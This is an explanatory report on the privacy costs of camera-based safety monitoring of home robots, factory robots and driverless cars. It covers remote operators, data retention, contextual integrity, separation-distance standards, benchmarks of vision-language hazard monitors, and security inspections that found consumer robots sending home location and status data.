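# Privacy costs of continuous camera monitoring used to keep robots and vehicles safe

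## What safety monitoring of robots and cars records, and about whom

Robots and self-driving cars can hurt people, and camera monitoring is one of the main ways their makers prevent it. Software checks the machine's camera footage for danger, and remote staff view the same footage when the software cannot handle a situation. In many cars, another camera points at the driver. These cameras record people at home, at work and on the road. The loss of privacy depends on how much the cameras capture, who receives the footage and how long they keep it. Researchers mostly study how far each of these can be reduced before safety suffers.

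Suppose a robot carrying laundry down the hallway of a family flat stops half a metre short of a two-year-old who has stepped out of a bedroom. The front camera's video shows the child half dressed, with the bedroom door open behind her. The robot's map of the flat shows an obstacle in the hallway at 07:42, and a line in its log gives the time, the distance, the label "person" and the command to stop. If the robot asked for help getting round the child, a remote operator, a person elsewhere who sees through the robot's sensors and can advise or control it, will also remember a stranger's hallway. The log line would be enough to count how often the robot stops for people, but of little use for finding out why it came as close as half a metre.

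### Who watches whom

A robot has to observe its surroundings to move. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on large AI models, divides such a robot into seven components. Perception turns the state of the room into observations, and the planning component works from the history of those observations, so some short-term memory is unavoidable, but moving about does not require long-term storage. The seven components also include infrastructure outside the robot, such as cloud services and telemetry (the status data a machine sends back to its maker). *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, devotes one of its four layers to the cloud, including privacy-sensitive data that flow from a fleet of robots to the AI models they share. In designs like these, camera frames can leave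 the house even when nothing goes wrong.

A safety monitor or a remote operator may watch the machine. A safety monitor is a system separate from the one that chooses the machine's actions. It looks for danger and can warn, stop the machine or call a person. Remote operators often watch less continuously than the word "monitoring" suggests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 driverless cars, or one for every 43. They answer particular requests from the driving software and do not follow a car through its trip. Home robots probably need more from their operators. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), general-purpose home robots can so far manage single tasks, and remote operation covers the rest, so sessions would be longer and take place indoors.

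Companies also differ in what their operators can see and hear. Aurora (2026), a driverless-truck company, and six other firms answered questions on this from US Senator Edward Markey early that year. Motional's agents see only the exterior cameras and get no sound from the cabin. Waymo's agents check whether cars are occupied and clean, which would seem to require a view inside. Tesla operators can talk with a rider who asks for help.

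Safety monitoring also records the people who supervise the vehicles. Driver monitoring systems, which usually use an infrared camera inside the car, estimate whether the driver is attentive, and European Union rules now require new cars to warn distracted drivers. Companies also monitor remote operators. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software and links the recording to that person's user ID. May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, records its agents' screens during their shifts, and Tesla has software that detects inattentive operators. These supervisors may be among the people recorded most thoroughly, though unlike passers-by they presumably know they are being recorded.

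### What the records are for

Companies have four reasons to use these records, and the reasons call for quite different data.

To stop short of a child, a robot needs the current view, the previous few seconds of footage and software fast enough to act. No one needs to keep the footage afterwards. A remote operator needs somewhat more, because a person has to understand the scene, but only during the session. May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streams to its agents once a session ends, which suggests that live assistance does not require storage.

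Investigating an accident requires a detailed record of a short period, including what the people involved saw and said. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the companies' answers, cites a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. A Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The senator's staff ask whether a slow connection had given the operator an outdated picture. An investigator could not determine this from video stored in the car, and would need the frames the operator received, their arrival times, and the operator's reply.

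Auditing tracks how a machine behaves over months, including how often it stops, how close it comes to people, and whether a software update made either worse. It requires records of many events, but often very little detail about each one. Motional reports that help with unusual static obstacles made up approximately 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and makes up approximately 6% now. To calculate these shares, the company needs a date and a category for each interaction but no picture of anyone. However, somebody has to assign the categories, and checking that work means looking at some footage. Tesla audits a selection of sessions each week. Figures on how often operators intervene identify nobody, but the public does not get them, and all seven companies declined to give them to the senator.

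The data can also be used to train the next model. Motional writes that route plans its staff have reviewed, together with data from the vehicle, can become training data that reduce the need for help later. *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator* (2025) notes that remote control of home robots yields similar material, because a robot can learn from the operator's actions. In *Beyond Tasks*, a proposal for pet-like companion robots, Menik and Jayalath (2026) describe a "data flywheel" in which a robot that attends to the household all day collects data while idle, learns from it and improves. They also ask how long such a robot should keep its data and how to protect bystanders, the people it records who neither own nor operate it, but leave both questions open.

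Using footage from one machine to train another serves a different purpose from oversight, in which someone checks what a machine did and can correct or stop it. Training will often make the next model safer, but this mostly benefits future customers and makes a child filmed in a hallway no safer at the time. Product development can still be a good reason to use the footage, but it needs its own justification. An investigator can stop once she knows the cause of an incident, while a training team can nearly always use more footage from more homes and has no obvious date for deleting any of it. 1X, the maker of the NEO household robot, tells owners that they can opt out of having their data used to improve the product, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. Such an opt-out would be reckless if the robot's safe operation depended on that use.

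One recording tends to serve several purposes, which makes promises about deletion hard to interpret. May Mobility discards the raw stream, but it records its agents' screens "for internal operational improvement and training purposes" (probably staff training). Those recordings presumably still contain the video that was on the screen.

### Who appears in the records, and who can agree

The owner of a home robot chose it and accepted its terms, but few of the other people it records did. A partner can at least object to the owner. Young children cannot meaningfully consent, so parents decide for them, and the parents' interests can differ from the children's. *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026) separates "checking in" on a child from "watching over" one, and proposes that parents and children negotiate what the robot shows, when, and to whom. A guest may not know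 that the robot has a camera or that a person might be watching through it.

A cleaner or carer may know she is being filmed but have no real choice, because she could lose her job if she objected. Factory workers are in much the same position when their employer installs the robots. A passenger who orders a driverless car has accepted terms in an app, but a friend riding along has not, and the car's cameras also film pedestrians who have had no dealings with the company.

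Consent can also lapse without anyone withdrawing it. According to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, agreement is rarely a single event when a resident's cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives visit.

The same 2026 paper on aged care adds that some people feel safer with monitoring and accept the intrusion, while others refuse sensors even when the sensors could help them.

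In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Helen Nissenbaum (2011) criticizes notice and consent for assuming that a person can understand every relevant fact when making a two-party agreement with whoever gathers the data. She was writing about websites, but the assumption fits a home robot even less well, because nobody knows at the time of purchase which accidents it will film, and more than two parties are usually involved.

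### A fall in the bathroom

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to a person who has been or could be identified. This includes an image of a face and a list of the times a known resident entered the kitchen. Data minimisation is the principle of collecting and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. Retention is how long the holder keeps a record before deleting it. Re-identification is working out which person or home a supposedly anonymous record describes.

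Minimisation limits how much data is collected but offers less guidance on where data may go. The most useful theory for that is contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum (2004) set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, an article on public surveillance. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. For example, what a patient tells a doctor may go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which it moves, such as consent, confidentiality or legal compulsion). Her example of a camera in a public place also applies to cars. People can see a passer-by looking at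 them but cannot see who is behind the camera. The transmission principle has therefore changed, even if nothing else has, which weakens the defence that any passer-by could have seen the same people.

Suppose an elderly man falls in his bathroom and his robot sends video to an emergency operator. A month later, the company passes the clip to the team that trains its fall detector.

| | To the emergency operator | To the training team |
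|---|---|---|
| Sender | the robot in his home | the company's archive |
| Recipient | someone whose job is to get him help | engineers and data labellers |
| Subject | the man | the man, and anyone who came to help him |
| Information type | he is on the floor now | an example of a fall |
| Transmission principle | he is in danger; in confidence, until help comes | the clip is useful; no fixed end |

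The first flow breaks an old norm, that strangers do not look into bathrooms. Nissenbaum's theory gives settled norms the benefit of the doubt without making them final. It then asks about the interests of the people affected, about wider ethical and political values, and about the purposes of the setting. For a man who cannot get up, all of these favour sending the video. (A camera that streamed from the bathroom all day in case he fell would be much harder to defend.)

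Approval of the first flow does not carry over to the second. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), which applies the theory to AI companies that refer users to the authorities, treats a change in any of the five elements as creating a new flow that needs its own justification. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) uses the term contextual migration for the general problem of information legitimately held in one setting moving to another with different norms. The training team has a real case for using the clip, since genuine falls are rarely filmed, actors' falls may be a poor substitute, and a better detector could save lives. But Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people lie to their doctors or stay away, which undermines the purpose of medicine. Similarly, a man who expects engineers to study him on his bathroom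 floor may well shut the robot out of the bathroom, and then it cannot call for help when he falls there. The second flow can therefore undo the good that justified the first. His agreement to this use of this clip after he had recovered would probably change this conclusion, but a clause in the purchase terms seems too weak to do so.

Nissenbaum's theory does not fit this case easily. The operator and the engineers may work for the same company, and an analyst who names "the company" as the recipient will find no new flow of information. Nissenbaum defines recipients by their roles, which helps. She also reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding use as a sixth parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded. That addition looks necessary for robots, because much of the dispute is about one firm using the same file for two purposes.

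The other problem is the reliance on norms. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that a theory that judges practices by established norms cannot show that an established practice is harmful. If every robot maker sent fall clips to its engineers for ten years, that would become the norm. Nissenbaum accepts that entrenched practices may simply be the ones the powerful prefer, and relies on the later steps of the analysis, which examine interests, values and purposes, to expose them. This answers the objection only if someone carries out those steps.

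### How large the records are, and how anonymous

Systems can save storage space by discarding the images and keeping only a derived representation, which is data that software computes from them, such as a map, a list of objects or a body skeleton. A single camera recording at 2 megabits per second produces about 21.6 GB a day. A skeleton of 17 body joints, with three coordinates per joint and four bytes per coordinate, takes 204 bytes. If one person is in view around the clock, logging the skeleton ten times a second produces about 176 MB a day, less than a hundredth of the video. A second person would double that amount.

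The amount of data stored is a poor guide to intrusion, however. A one-minute clip from the same camera takes 15 MB, so a robot that saved a minute of video around each of five stops a day would store 75 MB, less than half as much as the skeleton log. The clips would show faces and an untidy bedroom for five minutes, while the skeleton log would show where someone was, and in what posture, all day and night. It is not obvious which of the two a person would rather have on a company's server.

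Skeleton data can still identify people. Limb lengths and ways of walking differ between people, and researchers have re-identified individuals from skeleton data alone. Identification is easier inside a home, where there may be only four candidates. Nissenbaum also worries about what people can infer from such data. Companies tend to assume that if they may hold the raw data, they may hold whatever they derive from it. She suggests that the stricter norms for the derived information might govern the raw data instead, so if shopping records reveal a pregnancy, the norms for pregnancy should apply to them. By that reasoning, months of joint positions that reveal a man's walk is deteriorating deserve the protection of a medical record. She concedes that the theory struggles with data that seem to mean nothing in themselves, such as bare GPS coordinates or the impulses of a motion detector,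 and joint coordinates are close to this kind of data.

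## Tests of how much a safety monitor needs to see

A robot needs much less information to stop short of a child than to recognise that she is holding a knife. To stop, it needs only her distance, and factories already rely on sensors that measure little else. Recognising the knife requires interpreting the scene, and most systems proposed for this use camera images. Researchers have begun to test how many images such a monitor needs, how far back they must go, and how often it still makes mistakes.

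### Keeping a distance

Where people work beside robot arms, a factory can use speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows as a person approaches and stops before the person can reach it. The distance formula comes from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot cells. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the revision moved the formulas into Annex L, which is normative, so a robot cell must meet it to comply. The revision also ties the method more closely to functional safety, meaning the requirements on how reliably the sensors and stopping circuits work.

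The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. It adds up how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot travels before it starts braking, and how far it travels while braking. Two margins come on top. One covers how far a hand can get past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor registers it, and the other covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. With made-up but plausible values, the sum looks like this:

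| Term | Illustrative values | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 1.6 m/s for 0.1 s reaction plus 0.3 s stopping | 0.64 m |
| Robot travel before braking | 1.0 m/s for 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Braking distance | | 0.15 m |
| Margins for intrusion and position error | | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.09 m |

No term in the distance calculation depends on who the person is, so the robot stops at the same 1.09 m for everyone, and it would do so in the dark.

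*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a cell in which a horizontal laser scanner measures the smallest distance between worker and robot. The robot stops when the worker is inside an inner field and runs at full speed when the worker is outside a warning field. Between the two, its speed rises in proportion to the distance. If the inner field ended at 1.09 m and the warning field at 2.09 m, the robot would run at half speed when the worker was 1.59 m away. The cell also has a camera box that tracks the workers and builds heatmaps of where they stand, so that engineers can redraw the fields to save time and floor space. The robot can stop without the heatmaps, so a factory could presumably collect them for a few weeks and then remove the box.

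Coarser sensing requires more space. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a simpler formula from another standard, ISO 13855, to place a light curtain, a row of beams that detects objects crossing it. The required distance is a fixed approach speed (1.6 m/s for a walking body) times the total stopping time, plus eight times the amount by which the smallest object the curtain can detect exceeds 14 mm. A curtain that detects a 14 mm finger needs no extra distance, while one that detects only objects of 30 mm or more has to stand 128 mm further away.

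A robot can work closer to people and stop less often if its monitor measures more about how they move. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) note that standard monitoring assumes a constant walking speed, which causes unnecessary stops. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will get while the robot is stopping. Estimating acceleration from positions takes at least three measurements in quick succession, so the sensor has to follow the person briefly, but it doesn't need to capture their face.

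This method does not transfer easily to homes. The ISO standard does not cover places where the public or non-working adults have access. A walking robot's stopping time is also harder to bound than that of an arm bolted to the floor. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and stage of stride, so designers have to use the worst time they have measured. In a hallway a metre wide, a robot that kept 1.09 m from people would stop whenever anyone walked past. Slowing the robot hardly helps, because 0.64 m of the distance comes from the person's walking. Home robots will probably depend more on being too light and weak to hurt anyone they touch. ISO/TS 15066 also introduced a method for measuring the force and pressure of contact, and a robot that stays below a force limit does not need images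 of people.

### Dangers that depend on meaning

A scanner gives the same reading whether the gripper holds a sponge or a knife. A pan left on the heat is even harder for it to detect, since nothing moves and nobody comes near the pan. To detect such dangers, researchers have mostly used vision-language models, which are AI models that take images or video together with text and answer in text.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether these models can notice a household robot about to cause an accident. It has 438 videos, made with a video generator or a physics simulator. The causes of the accidents came from a language model and US hospital records of injuries. Annotators marked the robot's first movement towards the accident, the point of no return, and the impact. A warning counts as optimal if it comes after that first movement and at least 200 milliseconds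 before the point of no return. The table shows the percentage of videos in which the first warning came at each stage, for four single models and for HD-Guard, Pu and colleagues' own monitor.

| Monitor | Too early | Optimal | Late, but before the accident | After the accident or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9 | 13.9 | 19.0 | 29.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9 | 22.2 | 15.3 | 8.7 |
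| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.7 | 7.3 | 26.5 | 55.5 |
| HD-Guard | 24.9 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 32.2 |

The models that missed few accidents mostly avoided misses by warning before anything had gone wrong. Every model tested gave an optimal warning in less than a quarter of the videos. The best models now available are newer and would probably do better.

The "too early" column is not a false alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless moments that a monitor wrongly flags as dangerous, because every video in this benchmark contains a hazard. The column also depends on when the first sign of danger appears, which people found hard to judge. Two annotators' times for the same video differed by 1.09 seconds on average, and Pu and colleagues had 238 videos annotated again to settle such disagreements. Some of the early warnings may therefore have been justified.

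HD-Guard uses a small model and a large one. The small model grades the current frame green, yellow or red, checking one frame per second while the grade is green and five per second otherwise. A red grade stops the robot immediately. A yellow grade sends a few recent frames to the large model, which analyzes what the objects are, how they are moving and whether some physical rule makes the combination dangerous. Meanwhile, the small model keeps grading frames and can still stop the robot.

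This could also reduce the number of images processed, but the saving may be small. The small model is instructed to answer yellow whenever the robot is within 50 cm of any object or is holding something, and a robot doing housework almost always meets one of these conditions.

A separate test of frame rates is more encouraging for privacy. HD-Guard scored 23.5 out of 100 overall on the benchmark when it looked at one frame per second after the first sign of risk, 25.0 at five and 24.9 at ten. Pu and colleagues recommend five because some accidents happen within a second, but looking at five times as many images raised the score by only 1.5 points.

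HD-Guard flagged 86.5% of the accidents at some point, but in about 19% of the videos the flag came after the impact. Its average delay was 3.1 seconds. Replacing the 0.1-second reaction time in the factory example with 3.1 seconds raises the separation distance from 1.09 m to 8.89 m, which is longer than most living rooms. A monitor this slow can detect dangers that develop over many seconds, but preventing collisions requires something much faster. Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard makes up for the delay because it tends to warn about 2.4 seconds early. That may be true on average, but it does not help when a warning is late.

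In one such case, a robot spills water on a radio while watering a plant. The small model flagged the spill at 2.33 seconds, before the water reached the radio at 2.60 seconds, but the robot did not stop until 3.89 seconds. The large model finished at 8.11 seconds and rated the scene safe.

The single models tended to fail earlier in the process, by overlooking an object or not working out a hidden danger. GPT-5.1 rated every stage safe as a robot put a sealed plastic container into a microwave and closed the door. Qwen3-VL-30B on its own failed to infer hidden hazards 45.6% of the time, while HD-Guard, which uses a closely related large model, made no such errors. But HD-Guard stopped the microwave robot almost two seconds after the annotated point of no return. In another video, a robot lowered frozen food into hot oil. Ice crystals fell from the food early on, but the large model received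 only the latest frames, and HD-Guard did not stop the robot until the oil was already splashing.

### How much past video helps

The frozen food example suggests that a monitor needs some memory. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much, using 25 recordings of real robots moving around indoors or through outdoor crowds, 34,912 frames in all. Three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, rated the situation at each frame as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. They received the latest 2 to 32 frames, in steps of two, either alone or with the robot's own motion and laser distance readings. With 16 history lengths and two kinds of input, each model ran in 32 settings, for 96 runs in total.

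Longer histories did not reliably help. With images alone, Qwen's accuracy rose from 72.0% with two frames to 73.2% with 32, while InternVL's fell from 66.1% to 54.2%. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 66.9%, but its average score across the three ratings, which gives the rare unsafe frames as much weight as the common safe ones, fell from 38.8% to 35.0%. The clearest gain from a long history came when Qwen also had the motion and distance readings, but its accuracy rose only from 68.6% to 72.8%.

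These accuracies are less impressive than they look because about 71.6% of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have come within two percentage points of the best result. None of the 96 settings recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419. With images alone and 32 frames, Qwen wrongly flagged 8.3% of the safe frames, and recognised 30.9% of the potentially unsafe frames and none of the unsafe ones.

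Farooq and colleagues labelled the frames using bumper contacts and measured distances. For one robot, a frame was unsafe if the nearest obstacle in front was less than 0.35 m away. A few lines of code comparing a laser reading with a threshold would have classified nearly all of these frames correctly. A vision-language model looks like the wrong tool for this kind of danger, however much history it is given.

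Farooq and colleagues suggest that early warning matters more than recognising the unsafe moment itself, when the camera may be shaking or blocked. They counted a rating of "potentially unsafe" as a warning and checked its timing against 86 unsafe events. A warning was useful if the robot still had time to react and brake, and if it came no more than five seconds before the last moment at which braking would have worked (they also tried stricter limits). These are five of the 24 settings they checked:

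| Model and input | Frames | Useful | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, images only | 2 | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, images only | 6 | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| InternVL, images and sensors | 30 | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen, images and sensors | 6 | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen, images and sensors | 32 | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

The shortest history, two frames with no other sensors, gave the best result for useful warnings. Qwen was more accurate with 32 frames than with 6, but it missed more events. InternVL missed only two events in some settings, but a monitor that warns most of the time will miss very little, and most of InternVL's warnings came too early to be useful.

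Farooq and colleagues tested no more than 32 frames because longer inputs ran out of computer memory. That is about three seconds of video at ten frames per second, or half a minute at one per second. A pan left on the heat can take much longer than that to become dangerous, so the results don't show whether a monitor needs to remember the last twenty minutes. Even if it does, it may not need twenty minutes of video. A line of text recording that someone put a pan on a lit hob at 18:05 would probably be enough.

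Farooq and colleagues also checked whether the models were more confident when they were right. This affects privacy because a robot might call a remote operator, and so open a video link into the home, only when its monitor is unsure. When Qwen had images alone, its confidence was moderately correlated with being right, at 0.29 to 0.35. With the longest histories, InternVL's confidence was negatively correlated with being right, at about −0.5. A robot relying on that confidence would tend to call for help when the monitor was right and carry on when it was wrong.

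### Monitors that read the robot's own signals

A monitor can also look for signs of trouble inside the robot's control software. Many new robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Before each movement, the model computes an internal representation of the action, a long list of numbers. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to give every step a failure score based on these numbers.

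Park and colleagues labelled each complete run only as a success or a failure, which takes much less work than marking the moment when things went wrong but leaves that moment to be found in training. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest jump in a failed run's score and pushes the average after the jump above the average before it. They used a separate group of successful runs to set the alarm threshold so that no more than a given share of successful runs should set off an alarm. They reported averages over limits of 15%, 20% and 25%.

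The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. In simulated tasks, the detector scored 0.843, while a vision-language model that looked at the video frames up to the current moment scored 0.712. The detector took about a thousandth of a second per step and the vision-language model took 2.3 seconds. On a real robot arm, with tasks that were not in the training data, the detector scored 0.914 for handling cubes and 0.972 for kitchen objects, though each figure comes from only 40 runs. On a different simulated benchmark, it scored 0.713 on new tasks.

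Balanced accuracy does not give separate rates for missed failures and false alarms. A score of 0.843 could mean that the detector missed about 11% of failures with a 20% false alarm rate, or about 21% with a 10% false alarm rate. Either false alarm rate would be a nuisance at home, because a robot that did 20 tasks a day without trouble would still stop for no reason two to four times.

Park and colleagues note that the detector's action signals may not fully capture failures of perception. If the control model mistakes a glass for a plastic cup, the numbers behind its movements may look normal. The method also averages these numbers across the robot's joints, which can hide a fault in a single joint. A more serious limit for safety is that the detector is trained on whether the task succeeded, so it has little chance of catching a dangerous instruction that the robot carries out well. It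 will catch a dropped pan, but a robot that leaves a knife on a low table next to a toddler or puts a sealed container in the microwave has completed its task.

The detector improves privacy only partly. The robot still needs its cameras to move, but no second system has to read the video, and nobody has to store it for that purpose. The internal numbers come from images of the room, so it would be rash to assume they are harmless without testing what they reveal.

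Reading internal signals also requires access to the control model, which the buyer of a robot may not have. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works without that access. It was trained on 25 hours of robot recordings, which included the robot's commands and the state of its joints. Once installed, it uses only the task instruction and the latest eight time steps of images from two or three cameras. It takes about 0.2 seconds to identify the current phase of the task and detect whether something has failed and whether the task is finished.

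RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures on a real pair of robot arms packing reels, and 11 of 12 in a simulated sorting task. It never triggered a recovery when nothing was wrong in the 80 trials, though the true rate of such false alarms could still be as high as about 4% of trials. On a harder set of recordings, which deliberately included failed runs and mistakes by human operators, its average precision at detecting failures rose from 46% with 52 labelled training runs to 72% with 100. Average precision is a score that is higher when real failures are ranked above harmless moments.

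RoboMonitor is evidence that a camera-based monitor can be useful with a very short memory. However, it was trained on four specific tasks. Like Park and colleagues' detector, it detects failed tasks, and neither was tested with a child wandering into the scene.

### What generated homes leave out

HomeSafe-Bench gives its monitors an unusually good view. The template for its generated videos suggests a steady third-person shot that follows the action. A home robot has cameras on its head or wrists, and its own arm or the object it is carrying will often block them. If a monitor needed the third-person view, the household would have to put a fixed camera in every room and would lose much more privacy than the benchmark suggests.

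Generated accidents are also tidier than real ones. The annotators reasonably discarded videos that broke the laws of physics, but the remaining videos show only accidents that a language model thought of and a video generator could draw convincingly. Real homes have dim light, dirty camera lenses, pets and people who do unexpected things. The real recordings that Farooq and colleagues used avoid some of these problems, but they show robots only moving around, not cooking.

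The most serious gap in these tests is the lack of footage of ordinary life. A monitor that checked a new window of video every 1.5 seconds, as the single models did in HomeSafe-Bench, would make 38,400 checks in a 16-hour day. A false alarm rate of 1% would stop the robot 384 times a day, and the household would probably soon switch the monitor off. If the system also saved a clip at each alarm, it would build up an archive of footage showing no danger. A tolerable rate would be perhaps a few hundred times lower, which a benchmark of 438 accidents cannot measure.

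Properly measuring how often a home robot's safety monitor raises false alarms or misses dangers would take weeks of recordings from many real homes, which a privacy-minded design tries to avoid. False alarms could be partly measured without those recordings. The robot could process the video on board and keep only the time of each alarm, and the householder could note whether anything had really been wrong. Missed dangers are harder to count this way because they leave no alarm to check, and the household may never have noticed them unless someone got hurt or something broke.

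## What home and workplace robots have been found to collect and leak

A safety monitor could analyse a few frames and then discard them. Makers rarely publish enough detail to show whether their robots work this way, so outsiders have had to find out by buying robots and examining their storage and network traffic. Other details have come from leaks and court cases.

### Three robots under inspection

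Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, inspected a Hookii Neomow lawn mower, a HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner and a Hypershell X exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk). An AI agent did much of the work under human supervision. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops robot security software, so they have a commercial interest in finding robots insecure. But their measurements are specific enough for the makers to contest.

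| | Hookii mower | Hypershell exoskeleton | HOBOT window cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | GPS position, status, camera images, 3D maps of the property | step counts, altitude changes, walking patterns | position, floor-plan dimensions, dock location, cleaning schedule, hours of use |
| Where it went | position and status to a server in the US; images and maps found on the mower | the maker's servers, in China and elsewhere | Gizwits, a cloud company with servers in the US, China and the EU |
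| Encryption | none for position and status | not reported | not reported, except that software updates travel unencrypted |
| Consent | no opt-in, opt-out or notice found | no consent screen, and no way to export or delete one's history | no consent mechanism found; owners can delete an account, but get no confirmation that the data has gone |

The mower sent a short signal every five seconds and its GPS position every 30 seconds, starting as soon as it powered up. In one session, the researchers counted 8,472 packets totalling 566,669 bytes, or about 67 bytes each. Even this small amount of data revealed the location of the owner's home to anyone who could observe the traffic. The mower also has its own mobile-phone connection, which owners have no documented way to switch off, so blocking it on the home Wi-Fi would not stop the transmissions.

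Far more data stayed on the mower, which stored over 8.4 GB, including 456 MB of 3D property maps showing the boundary, the mowing zones and the position of the charging station. It saved camera images only when something went wrong, such as a navigation failure, and then kept ten or more frames. This event-triggered recording limited the images to about 18 MB, or 0.2% of the stored data.

It is unclear whether the maps and images ever left the mower. The paper's list of flaws describes them as transmitted, but its more detailed privacy analysis found them only in local storage. The analysis also found more than 20 attempts to upload files within 40 seconds, but did not identify what the files contained. Even if everything stayed on the mower, anyone on the same home network could read its storage.

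Hookii's servers were no safer. The researchers could list 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could send them commands. They also found that a computer in Slovenia had been connected for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 MB. If that data came from all 267 robots, it averaged roughly 55 KB per robot per day, which is enough for status messages but far too little for the maps. The paper does not establish who was using the computer, which might have belonged to a contractor doing ordinary work.

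The paper mentions no camera on the exoskeleton, but its data may be the most intimate of the three, because records of how someone walks can amount to health data, as skeleton logs can. Hypershell's servers released owners' email addresses and usage histories without checking who requested them. The researchers also gained access to a support mailbox with an estimated 3,300 messages, and to a database with at least 64 customer tickets. When they tried to report the flaws, Hypershell replied that it was not accepting such reports.

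The evidence for the window cleaner is the vendor's own list of 34 data fields. One field carries 126 bytes of position data every 0.7 seconds, or about 650 KB an hour. Others hold the week's cleaning schedule and whether the device is online, which an outsider might use to guess when people are at home. Some fields may be empty in practice.

The paper's legal conclusions deserve less weight than its measurements. For the mower, a document generated during the assessment listed violations of 21 articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but this is an accusation, not a regulator's finding. For the window cleaner, the researchers tried 18 likely web addresses for requesting, exporting or deleting personal data and found none that worked. A company can also answer such requests by email, so this proves little. The mower gave no notice or choice, which is stronger evidence.

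Encryption would have hidden the mower's coordinates, but not the size, timing and direction of its messages. Gong and colleagues describe earlier studies in which observers used this information to work out when a robot vacuum was cleaning and what routine its household followed. Other studies used the same method to reconstruct the workflow around industrial and collaborative robots. Outsiders could therefore learn a factory's shift patterns from a robot's messages without being able to read them.

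### What a humanoid sends home

Humanoid robots carry more sensors than a mower. Outsiders have examined the G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, most closely. In *Cybersecurity AI*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the study of the three consumer robots, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) captured ten minutes of the data that a G1 sent to remote servers. The robot encrypts this traffic, so they recorded it just before encryption. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers out, but it also stops owners from checking what their own robot sends.

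The G1 sent a status message of about 4.5 KB every 300 seconds, containing battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's orientation, readings from every joint, a list of running software and the load on its computer. The longer account of the same work, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), adds that the connections opened within five seconds of start-up and that the researchers found no privacy policy, request for consent or opt-out.

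Neither paper shows that pictures or sound left the robot. The G1 records sound continuously, its camera can film in high definition, and its software includes a component for streaming video to the cloud. No light or sound alerts people nearby that it is recording. But Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre state that their limited inspection could not confirm that anyone was collecting audio, video or spatial data this way. The longer report still calls the G1 an espionage platform, which goes well beyond what the captured data support.

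The amount of data the robot sent gives a rough check on whether it was streaming video or speech. In ten minutes it sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 bytes to another, about 215 KB in total, or less than 3 kilobits per second. A camera recording at 2 megabits per second would have produced 150 MB in that time, about 700 times as much, and even heavily compressed speech usually needs at least twice the observed rate. The longer report also gives transmission rates of 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second, but these probably describe short bursts, because steady flows at those rates would together have added up to more than 100 MB.

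So the robot almost certainly did not stream video to those two servers during those ten minutes. It might at other times, for example when someone starts a video call or a support session. The 215 KB also excludes a third connection, which the robot's chat software uses and which could carry transcripts of conversations.

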